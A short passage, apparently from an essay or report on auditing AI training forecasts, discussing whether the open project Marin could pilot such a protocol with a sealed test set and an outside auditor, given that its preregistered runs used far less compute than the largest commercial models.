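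Marin, the open project that already publishes its forecasts in advance, could try most of the protocol without revealing any secrets. It would mainly need a sealed test set and an outside auditor. But its largest preregistered runs used about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute in the example above, so a pilot there could show whether the procedure works but not what happens at the scale of the largest commercial models.
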